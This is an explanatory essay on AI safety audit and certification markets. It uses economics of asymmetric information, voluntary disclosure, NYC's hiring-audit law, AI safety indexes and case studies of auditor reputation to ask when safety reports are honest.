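# Certification and audit markets for AI safety: incentives for honest reporting

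## What do auditors, raters and certifiers do, and where can a safety report go wrong?

In certification and audit markets for AI safety, outside organisations examine AI developers' claims about their systems and give a verdict that others can rely on. A developer may claim that its model will refuse to help build a biological weapon, or that thieves could not copy the model from its servers. Hardly anyone outside the company can check such claims, because the evidence lies in internal test results, training records and security arrangements. Part of that evidence should stay there, since a full account of a safeguard would also help people who want to get round it. Investors face a similar problem with company accounts, as do shoppers with electrical goods, and in both cases professional checkers have emerged to deal with it.

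An auditing trade is forming in AI. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, executives of six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document in September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Hiring one does not guarantee an accurate report, because the checker may fail to find the truth or may find it and not report it.

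### Why outsiders cannot judge a safety claim

A market has asymmetric information when one side knows more than the other. The classic analysis is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for bad used cars. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001) sets out a simplified version with only two qualities, which is easy to illustrate with numbers. The figures here are invented.

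Suppose careful developers make half of the AI models on sale and careless developers the other half. A business would pay $100 for access to a careful developer's model and $40 for a careless one's. A careful developer has to pay for testing and safeguards, so it needs at least $80 per customer, while a careless one needs only $20. If buyers could tell the models apart, both kinds would sell, and each sale would produce a combined gain of $20 for buyer and seller. But buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer at most the average value, $70. That is less than careful developers need, so they withdraw. Buyers then realize that only careless models remain, and the price drops to $40 or less.

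If careless sellers make up a share λ of the market, the average value is 100 − 60λ. Careful developers stay only while that average is at least 80, so the market can include some careless sellers without collapsing, provided their share is no more than one third.

Akerlof also described a case in which the market collapses entirely. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only the cars worth *p* or less to them. The average quality of those cars is *p*/2, which buyers value at 0.75*p*, less than the asking price. At a price above 2, owners offer every car, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. Nobody trades at any price, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty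 includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money that cheated customers lose.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in its case for AI audits: responsible developers bear higher safety costs, while less cautious rivals can make similar claims more cheaply. This is a prediction from theory, and the strength of the effect depends on how much buyers care about safety.

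Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, licences and professional certificates. In discussing schools, he noted that grades can reveal a pupil's talent to employers only if employers trust the school, so even talented pupils lose out if their school is unreliable. Likewise, a buyer who cannot judge an AI developer may be no better able to judge the developer's certifier.

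The used-car story is too optimistic for AI safety in one respect, because the buyer of a lemon eventually finds out. Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives the examples of clothes, which shoppers can inspect before they pay, and wine, which they learn about by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added another class, credence goods, whose quality stays hidden even after use.

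Car repair is the standard example. The customer can see that the car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*). *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) attributes the problem to two conditions: only the seller has the expertise, and the same seller both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair. The problem seems to occur in medicine too. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations.

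Like a mechanic, an AI developer both diagnoses the problem (how dangerous the model is) and decides how much to do about it. But while a mechanic gains by doing too much, a developer gains by doing too little. A car that gets too little work breaks down again, whereas a missing safeguard against weapons research may never show in ordinary use. A year without disaster could mean that the model is well guarded or that the developer was lucky. Audits are credence goods too, since the reader of a clean report cannot see how hard the auditor looked.

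### Self-reports, evaluations, audits, ratings and certificates

News coverage tends to use these words interchangeably, although they describe quite different amounts of checking.

A self-report is a developer's own account of its safety. In AI, this is usually a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and summarises test results. NPR found that system cards often give little detail on how the company reached those results. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

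Evaluation covers any work that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation behind it. Most often, researchers test a model by giving it questions or staged situations and studying its responses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, tested OpenAI's Astra model this way before its release. Such a test can show whether a model managed certain tasks under certain conditions, but not whether the company keeps its promises.

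An audit addresses that further question. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. For leading AI developers, they also require deep access to non-public information. They wrote that, by this standard, auditing of frontier AI did not yet exist at the end of 2025. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and they did count that review among the first, modest instances of such auditing.

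A rating is a published grade or score that lets readers compare companies. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using public material and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic came first with a C+. The reviewers could not inspect internal records as an auditor would, so a rating of this kind covers more companies than an audit does, but in less depth.

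Certification is a statement, usually pass or fail, that a person, product or organisation meets a set standard. Firms routinely pay laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories to test consumer products for certification, but certification of frontier AI has barely begun. In one early step, the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance venture, has proposed a standard. Brundage and colleagues cite it to show how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. A certificate is easy to use because it reduces a long examination to a single result, but readers can easily infer more from that result than the examination supports.

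### The parties to an audit

The auditee is the company being examined, and the auditor is the outside party that examines it and reports. The report's readers are corporate customers, insurers, investors, regulators and the public. They act on the report without seeing the evidence, and many will not see the full report. Brundage and colleagues expect boards and some regulators to receive the full text, and everyone else to receive a redacted or summarised version.

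Because readers cannot judge the auditor, older systems add a body that oversees auditors. This body may grant or withdraw accreditation, which is formal approval to do the work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI, whose standards the government would approve. AI evaluators have worked with much less oversight. Those who spoke to NPR described no common rules for dealing with developers or for what a report must include, although several organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard on working conditions and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

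### Where the truth drops out

A safety report can go wrong because the company being audited decides which models, records and staff the auditor sees, and it may leave out a training run that went badly. An auditor can verify every document it receives and still not know what is missing, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest, which nobody can yet reach.

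Selection can happen without a lie, as when a developer gives an evaluator too little time. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, but SecureBio, which had already narrowed its assessment, got four. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

The auditor can then soften the finding by changing "We found serious weaknesses" to "we identified opportunities for improvement", or by moving a bad result to an appendix. The motive is clearest when the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, but an unpaid auditor can have one too. METR takes no payment from AI companies, yet it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. This disclosure is evidence that METR faces pressure, but not that it gave in.

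Even when the company and the auditor are honest, a reader can mistake a narrow finding for a broad one. SecureBio's test concerned biology. A customer who concludes from a good result that Astra is safe is also making assumptions about cybersecurity, reliability and company management, for which the test gives no evidence. Even within the tested subject, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR, it is hard to be sure that results apply much beyond the settings of the test. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems.

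Readers can make the same mistake with ratings. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the highest grade for information sharing was B+, while the highest for existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, was D+. The overall C+ does not show that difference. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned its readers, many of whom buy software for businesses, that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. Accountants have long had a similar problem, called the expectations gap, in which the public believes that a clean audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while the auditor has promised much less.

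### Honest mistakes and dishonest reports

When an accident follows a clean report, the auditor may have missed the fault, or may have seen it and kept quiet. More time, better tests and deeper access help auditors find faults, but they don't make an auditor report a fault it has already found. Whether it does depends on who pays the auditor, who can dismiss it, and what happens if someone later discovers the concealment.

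For AI, the direction of a report's errors is probably a weaker test of whether they are honest mistakes or deliberate shading than it sounds. The test relies on honest mistakes falling on both sides and shaded reports favoring only the auditee. But an evaluator with four days to search is more likely to overlook a danger than to imagine one, so honest work done in a hurry will also tend to favor the developer.

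Auditors need competence to guard against mistakes and independence to guard against dishonesty, but it is hard to find both in the same people. Developers know their own systems best. In *Independent Evaluations*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration judged internal evaluations more mature than independent ones, but noted that organisations may go easier on themselves than an outsider would. Most outsiders with enough skill acquired it near the companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that real experts will probably have crossed paths in their careers with the people they assess. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff and has disclosed close personal relationships between the two groups. An auditor from a distant field would have no such ties, but might not know which records to ask for.

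### Harm to people who are not customers

In Akerlof's market, the buyer of a defective used car bears the loss. That gives buyers a reason to pay for inspection and honest sellers a reason to offer it. Much of the harm that AI safety work tries to prevent falls on people other than the buyer. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have bought anything from the developer, while an insurer or retailer that uses the same model to answer letters loses nothing.

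Suppose, again with invented figures, that a strict audit costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, 5% of which customers would have suffered. The audit's net benefit to society is $90 million, but customers will not pay $10 million for it because it is worth only $5 million to them.

Business customers care about some kinds of safety, such as whether a model leaks their data or deletes their files, and market demand may well support good audits of those things. Brundage and colleagues expect companies that pass rigorous audits to win business, particularly from governments and regulated industries. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out or sell such checks, though the argument does not depend on that. They also point out that one notorious accident can set back a whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, so developers share an interest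 in one another's caution. But each company pays for its own audit in full and receives only part of the benefit, so this shared interest is a weak motive for any one of them. Some customers may even prefer a lenient auditor, because a strict one could delay a model they are waiting for or restrict a capability they use.

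## Will safe developers reveal the truth without being forced?

Customers may care too little about safety to pay for strict audits, but if they reward it at all, a developer with good test results gains by publishing them. Readers can then grow suspicious of developers that publish nothing, so the best of those publish too, which makes the rest look worse still. Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* set out the argument in 1981. In its pure form, it implies that every seller but the worst will disclose voluntarily, so governments need not force anyone to. Evidence from a laboratory, New York employers and AI companies suggests that the process often stops well short of that.

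### The unravelling argument

Suppose AI developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can publish proof of it or stay silent, but it cannot publish a false score. Every developer wants readers to think it is as safe as possible. If a developer stays silent, readers assume its score is the average for all silent developers.

If nobody publishes, readers assume 50, so every developer above 50 does better by publishing. The silent developers then range from 0 to 50, and readers lower their estimate to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now want to publish too, which lowers the estimate to 12.5, and so on. The process ends only at 0, where the worst developer has nothing to gain from disclosure. Developers can work out in advance where the process leads, so they need not go through these rounds one at a time.

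Now suppose that publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 10 points of readers' esteem. Call *t* the quality at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and silence. Developers below *t* stay silent, so readers assume that a silent developer's quality is *t*/2. The developer at *t* gets *t* − 10 if it publishes and *t*/2 if it does not. The two are equal when *t* is 20, so developers below 20 stay silent and readers assume their quality is 10. That estimate is right on average, but readers cannot tell a developer at 19 from one at 1.

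The cut-off is always twice the cost, and at a cost of 50 nobody publishes. Even a modest cost therefore keeps those at the bottom of the range from publishing. That may not matter much to a shopper who can avoid every seller that doesn't publish. It matters more in AI safety, because the least careful developers may cause most of the harm and the people harmed may never have chosen a developer.

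### Where the assumptions fail

The argument assumes that sellers can prove what they disclose, that disclosure costs little, that readers know who has something to disclose, and that readers treat silence with suspicion. None of these conditions fully holds for AI developers.

Proof is scarce because so much of the published evidence is self-reported, and companies can inflate it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims for its index and has to assume that official reports are truthful. When the institute asked companies in 2025 about outside testing before release, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) ticked "yes" but would not name the testers. If a careless company can give that answer as easily as a careful one, it does not help readers tell them apart.

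Disclosure can also harm the developer. A detailed report may help attackers and competitors, and a published test failure can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. These risks differ between companies, so a developer that stays silent may be hiding a bad result or protecting a good security system.

Some developers may have run no test. Suppose publishing is free again, but one developer in five, chosen at random, has no result to publish, and readers cannot tell which ones. These developers have an average quality of 50, which raises readers' estimate of every silent developer. The process of disclosure then stops at about 31. Developers with results below that stay silent, and readers cannot distinguish them from those with no results.

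Trusting readers also lead some developers to stay silent. If a quarter of readers ignore silence and still assume 50, while the rest reason correctly, every developer below 20 stays silent even when disclosure is free. A disclosure cost of 10 alone produces the same cut-off. With both, the cut-off rises to 36.

### Do people treat no news as bad news?

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested readers' scepticism in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it to another player, the receiver, or withhold it, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

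If receivers are fully sceptical, this game unravels completely. Senders with a 5 reveal it, then those with a 4, and so on down to 2, so a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1. If receivers instead guess, say, 2.5 when they see nothing, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it.

Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of the withheld numbers. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed, and found that how much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react. Those expectations were accurate on average. So the senders were deliberately taking advantage of the receivers' trust rather than staying silent out of confusion.

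The receivers lacked scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback, which makes the result more worrying for AI safety than for many consumer markets. A diner who ignores a missing hygiene grade may get food poisoning and learn to look for the grade. AI safety is a credence good, so its buyers seldom get such feedback. Insurers and regulators, who compare many developers over several years, have a better chance of learning to interpret silence than a customer who chooses a model once. A VoxEU article argues that policymakers should help customers interpret silence. A regulator could do this by publishing a list of developers that declined to answer a particular question.

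### New York's hiring audits

Such a list is useful only if the question applies to everyone on it. New York City ran into this problem with Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to score or screen job applicants. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, employers may use such a tool in the city only if they have ensured that it has had a bias audit and have given the required notices. Employers must hire an independent auditor every year to check for race and gender bias, and must post the results on their websites. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

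Disclosure is nominally compulsory, but in practice employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

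In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 students to look for the audits in autumn 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the team found 18 that had posted audit reports and 13 that had posted notices telling applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted audits. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University students, so the rates may differ in other parts of the job market.

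About 95% of employers had posted no audit, but that does not show they were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that the rules did not cover its software, or might have commissioned an audit without publishing it. Wright and colleagues list seven explanations in all, and they use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

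The published audits reported suspiciously good results. An impact ratio compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio for women is 0.76. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and may prompt an investigation. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing trade said in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fail this test. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer removed a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Selective publication fits this evidence well, though Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were publishing only favourable results and said that faulty measurement was also possible.

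Staying silent may also have been cheaper. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost far more, and the law does not protect an employer that publishes a bad audit from facing one. Job seekers could hardly punish silent employers either, since even trained students struggled to find and recognise the reports.

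More audits appeared later. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public audits from July 2023 to early November 2024. That count has the same limitation, because nobody knows how many there should have been.

An enforcement agency could check whether silent employers are hiding violations by demanding their records, but New York's agency mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the agency had found one. So at least some of the silence probably concealed violations. The agency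 has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Lawmakers could easily repeat the mistake in AI safety laws. If developers are allowed to decide whether their own models are dangerous enough to need an audit, outsiders will learn very little from the absence of one.

### Public indexes as a source of pressure

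Outsiders can make silence more damaging to developers by scoring every major developer, whether or not it cooperates. In the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, five of the nine companies answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai), and those five ranked highest.

Unravelling predicts this pattern, but the scoring method produces some of it. Responding to the survey is one of the indicators, and the responses give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. So it is unclear whether safer companies are more willing to answer or answering makes a company look safer. The two groups were also barely separated. Z.ai, which answered, scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud, which did not, scored 0.87, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

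xAI's behaviour fits the theory less neatly. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, it volunteered that it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before release, which is exactly the kind of answer that a company should want to withhold. For the 2026 edition xAI did not return the survey, the first time it had failed to do so, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing answers may have contributed, but the index also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so the company might have dropped anyway.

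A separate index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores only disclosure. Researchers at Stanford and other universities gave each of 13 developers one point for each of 100 items it adequately disclosed, such as the sources of its training data or the computing power it used. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. A company could earn a high score by describing poor practices in full.

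The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Changes in method make these movements hard to interpret. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, and companies used them to release previously unpublished information. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. Still, some of the decline was real. The developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

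Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. If unravelling were at work among the largest developers, each would try to show a little more than the next. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from a high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers ask more questions before signing a contract, though three companies are too few to establish that.

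### How to score missing information

Anyone who compiles such an index has to decide how to score blanks. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the scoring sheet behind Google's result, records that Google declined to give further details of its training data "for security reasons". The scorers noted that Google had explained its refusal but still marked the item as not disclosed. This is fair in an index of transparency, because the information was missing whatever the reason. The same blank is harder to score in an index of safety, where the reason matters.

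In his notes on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes the problem assessors face when a developer withholds information. If they make their best guess about what is missing, any developer doing worse than they would guess is better off disclosing nothing. If they give a bad score for the missing information, developers have a reason to disclose, but the score is no longer an honest estimate of risk. The developer can then tell its staff, and others with inside knowledge, that the assessors don't know what is going on.

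In the example with a disclosure cost of 10, an assessor who scores silent developers at their true average quality of 10 is accurate on average, but everyone below 20 stays silent. If the assessor scores silent developers at 0 instead, every developer above 10 publishes, and the share that discloses rises from 80% to 90%. Those who still stay silent have an average quality of 5, so the assessor understates their quality by an average of 5 points.

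That looks worthwhile only because every developer in the example loses the same amount by disclosing. Suppose a developer has a quality of 80, but its security arrangements are so sensitive that it would lose 85 points by publishing them. It will stay silent under either policy, so a score of 0 would understate its quality by 80 points. The penalty would produce no disclosure and would give the developer's staff good reason to dismiss the index.

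AI Lab Watch, a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman rated AI companies' safety practices, initially gave Google a poor score for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Shlegeris reports that some people at Google DeepMind said this made the site less credible or usable. Stein-Perlman had warned readers that objective criteria based on public information were a poor measure of security. Google's staff had an interest in a better score, but they could also see evidence that he could not.

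The Future of Life Institute partly avoids the choice by leaving some questions out of its index. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, so the index does not grade that protection. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. Reviewers therefore don't have to guess, but a company with weak protection loses nothing by keeping quiet. The institute concedes that even where the index does give a grade, poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice.

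An index could reduce the confusion between secrecy and poor security by publishing a risk estimate with an uncertainty range, alongside a separate disclosure score. A secretive but well-defended company would then get a wide range and a low disclosure score instead of being wrongly rated insecure. This would put enough pressure on careless companies only if readers acted on the disclosure score, and the laboratory results give some reason to doubt that they would.

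A developer can also show sensitive evidence privately to an auditor, who publishes a conclusion without the facts behind it. This makes disclosure less risky for the developer, although Shlegeris points out that developers will have more to lose by sharing information if the auditor's results make them easy to compare with their rivals. Readers also have to take the auditor's word for what the evidence contained.

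## When does the fear of losing a good name keep an auditor honest?

The usual argument for trusting an auditor is that its business depends on its reputation. If readers catch it lying, they stop believing its reports, and developers then have no reason to pay for them. Whether that threat is enough to keep the auditor honest depends on how much it stands to lose, how soon, and how likely it is to be caught.

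### The basic condition

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of π every year for as long as readers trust it. It values money next year at δ times money today, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now and a dollar in two years is worth 81 cents. The auditor's future profits are then worth

δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ).

Now a developer offers the auditor something worth *g* for one false report. It might be a consulting contract, or simply a promise not to hire someone else. The exposure probability, *d*, is the chance that someone later discovers the falsehood and traces it to the auditor, which then loses all its later business. Honesty pays when

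*g* ≤ *d*δπ/(1 − δ).

With π = 1 and δ = 0.9, the auditor's good name is worth nine years' profit in future business, whatever the value of *d*. If *d* is 50%, a lie costs the auditor 4.5 years' profit on average, so only a very large bribe would tempt it. If *d* is 2%, the average cost is 0.18 years' profit, so a bribe worth more than about nine weeks' profit would be enough.

A good name gives an auditor a reason to stay honest only if it brings profit that the auditor could not earn as easily in other work. An auditor whose fees barely cover its costs has almost nothing to lose, however famous it is.

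### Large auditors, high fees and few competitors

Often an auditor's only incentive to misreport is the prospect of keeping the client. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that large audit firms resist this pressure better, because a firm that cheats to keep one client risks losing all its others, and a large firm has more to lose.

Suppose an honest report is certain to lose the auditor a client that supplies a share *s* of its profits, while a dishonest report has a probability *d* of being exposed, in which case the auditor loses all its clients. An honest auditor keeps 1 − *s* of its profits, and a dishonest one keeps 1 − *d* on average, so honesty is at least as profitable when *d* is at least as large as *s*. An auditor with 100 equally profitable clients needs a 1% chance of exposure to stay honest, while one with four needs a 25% chance. Arruñada (2000),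 in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats the spread of fees across clients as the key private incentive for good auditing.

However, the people who deal with a client work in a local office, where that client may matter far more than it does to the whole firm. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied American clients of the five largest accounting firms, using the clients' sales as a stand-in for the fees they paid. No client made up even 0.2% of a firm's total, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's. Offices were stricter with their biggest clients, although DeAngelo's reasoning implies they would be more lenient. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, those that made up the largest shares of their office's total were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive the year.

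Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the greater publicity and larger lawsuits that follow a failed audit of a big client. Their data cannot separate fear of a bad name from fear of being sued. Francis, who held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, sent the findings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2000, the year before Enron collapsed. The commission was then considering whether to ban auditors from consulting for their audit clients.

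Fees matter as well as size. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that meets a new producer in each period. Each producer has one item to sell, with a quality anywhere from 0 to 1. Buyers pay what they believe the item is worth. They learn the truth after using it and never again trust a certifier that has lied.

A certification fee of *p* works like the disclosure cost in the unravelling example: only producers with a quality above 2*p* pay it, and the rest sell for their average quality, *p*. A false certificate of top quality would raise the price to 1, and the maker of a poor product would therefore pay a bribe of up to 1 − *p*. Assume that inspection costs nothing and that no part of a bribe is lost in passing it secretly. The certifier's honest profit per period is then *p*(1 − 2*p*) on average, and the basic condition becomes

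1 − *p* ≤ δ*p*(1 − 2*p*)/(1 − δ).

At a fee of 0.05, honesty requires a discount factor of at least 0.955, so the certifier must care a great deal about the future. At a fee of 0.25, which earns a monopolist the most, a discount factor of 0.857 is enough. Raising the fee to 0.29 lowers the requirement slightly, to 0.854. The certifier earns a little less at that fee, but uncertified products sell for more because better ones are now among them, so their makers gain less from bribery.

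Competition makes honesty harder to sustain in this model. With δ at 0.9 and a fee of 0.25, a single certifier's future business is worth 1.125, more than the largest bribe of 0.75. If two certifiers share the same work, each has only 0.56 to lose, while the largest bribe is still 0.75. At that discount factor, no fee would keep both of them honest. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. He uses the same reasoning to explain why producers hire a certifier instead of relying on their own reputations. The certifier has the future business of many producers to lose, but can collect only one producer's bribe at a time.

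These results depend on buyers always discovering a lie and always punishing it. A dominant auditor may be hard to punish. The policy researcher Keller Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because they did not want even fewer of them. Market concentration can therefore give an auditor more to lose while also making punishment less likely.

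### Earning trust and then spending it

An auditor can also build a good reputation and then sacrifice it by reporting dishonestly when the profit is large enough. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models this for credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. In the model, as *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) describes it, some agencies always tell the truth, while others do so only when it is profitable, and investors cannot tell which kind they are dealing with. A good record makes investors more confident, which lets the agency charge more for a high rating. The agency earns nothing from a low rating, because the borrower's project does not go ahead.

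An opportunistic agency that earns most of its income from complex products is lax some of the time at any level of reputation, and it inflates ratings every time once its reputation is good enough. Reputation keeps an opportunistic agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from elsewhere. Trust raises *g* in the basic condition because a trusted agency can sell a false rating for more, and a boom in complex products raises *g* further. As they expected, Mathis and colleagues found that the share of subprime mortgage securities with the top grade rose over eight years, other things being equal. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro reach a similar conclusion in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*. In their model, agencies are more likely to be inaccurate in booms than in recessions.

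Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, dispute that reputation is so weak. They argue that it does keep ratings sound, and that regulators' reliance on ratings is more likely to be the source of distortion. If the rules require a rating, borrowers will buy one whether or not investors believe it, so an agency that loses its good name can keep its customers. Jeon and Lovo see some truth in both views. Discredited AI certifiers could also keep their customers if a law rewarded developers for holding a certificate but left those certifiers in business.

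### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's false accounts. It later admitted shredding a significant number of documents, and prosecutors indicted it on March 14, 2002. Its clients left and the firm collapsed. The theory assumes this kind of punishment, but the prospect of it had not kept the Enron audit honest. Perhaps Andersen thought exposure unlikely. Or perhaps its staff in Houston, where Enron was based, had more to gain from keeping Enron happy than they would personally lose if the firm failed.

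Researchers have argued over whether investors came to doubt Andersen's other audits. Chaney and Philipich, in *Shredded Reputation* (2002), found that shares in its other clients fell in the three days after Andersen admitted the shredding. The fall was 2% across 284 large companies and 4% for clients of the Houston office, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002).

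But the oil price dropped sharply at the same time. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, showed that oil and the mix of industries among Andersen's clients could explain the difference, including the worse result in Houston. They also found little sign of a reputation effect around two other Enron-related events. Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006), in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, found that clients' shares fell on news of the indictment. But by then those companies could expect to pay for a change of auditor, which would lower their value even if their accounts were perfect.

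American cases are also harder to interpret because shareholders there can sue an auditor for a bad audit. A rich auditor therefore also acts as a kind of insurer, and its clients' shares may fall after a scandal because investors have lost that insurance rather than their trust in its audits. German law has long shielded auditors from most such claims, so the widely publicised accounting scandal at ComROAD, a listed German company audited by KPMG, is a better test of reputation. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that KPMG's clients lost 3% of their market value around the events of the scandal. The loss was greater for companies that probably needed a good audit more. More clients than usual also dropped KPMG that year, mostly small, recently listed companies like ComROAD.

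This is fairly good evidence that investors care about an auditor's name for its own sake. It is weaker evidence that the name keeps auditors honest, because share prices measure the punishment after exposure, not the lies that fear prevented. KPMG also survived. If an exposed auditor loses only a tenth of its business, the right side of the condition shrinks to a tenth of its previous value, and a 50% chance of exposure deters only bribes worth less than 0.45 years' profit.

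### When customers reward leniency

Concern for its reputation makes a business try to please its customers, who may not want accuracy. California required drivers to get an emission certificate every two years when they renewed a vehicle's registration, and let them choose a private garage to do the test. Clean exhaust benefits everyone, but the driver mainly wants to pass. Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that drivers were generally able to give garages a reason to help them pass.

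Private inspectors failed about 20% of vehicles, but tests that state officials ran separately at the roadside suggest that about 40% would otherwise have failed. The inspectors were lenient even though their garages could have made money by failing cars and repairing them. The exception was late-model cars inspected at new-car dealers, where a warranty covered the repairs, so the owner had less reason to mind a failure.

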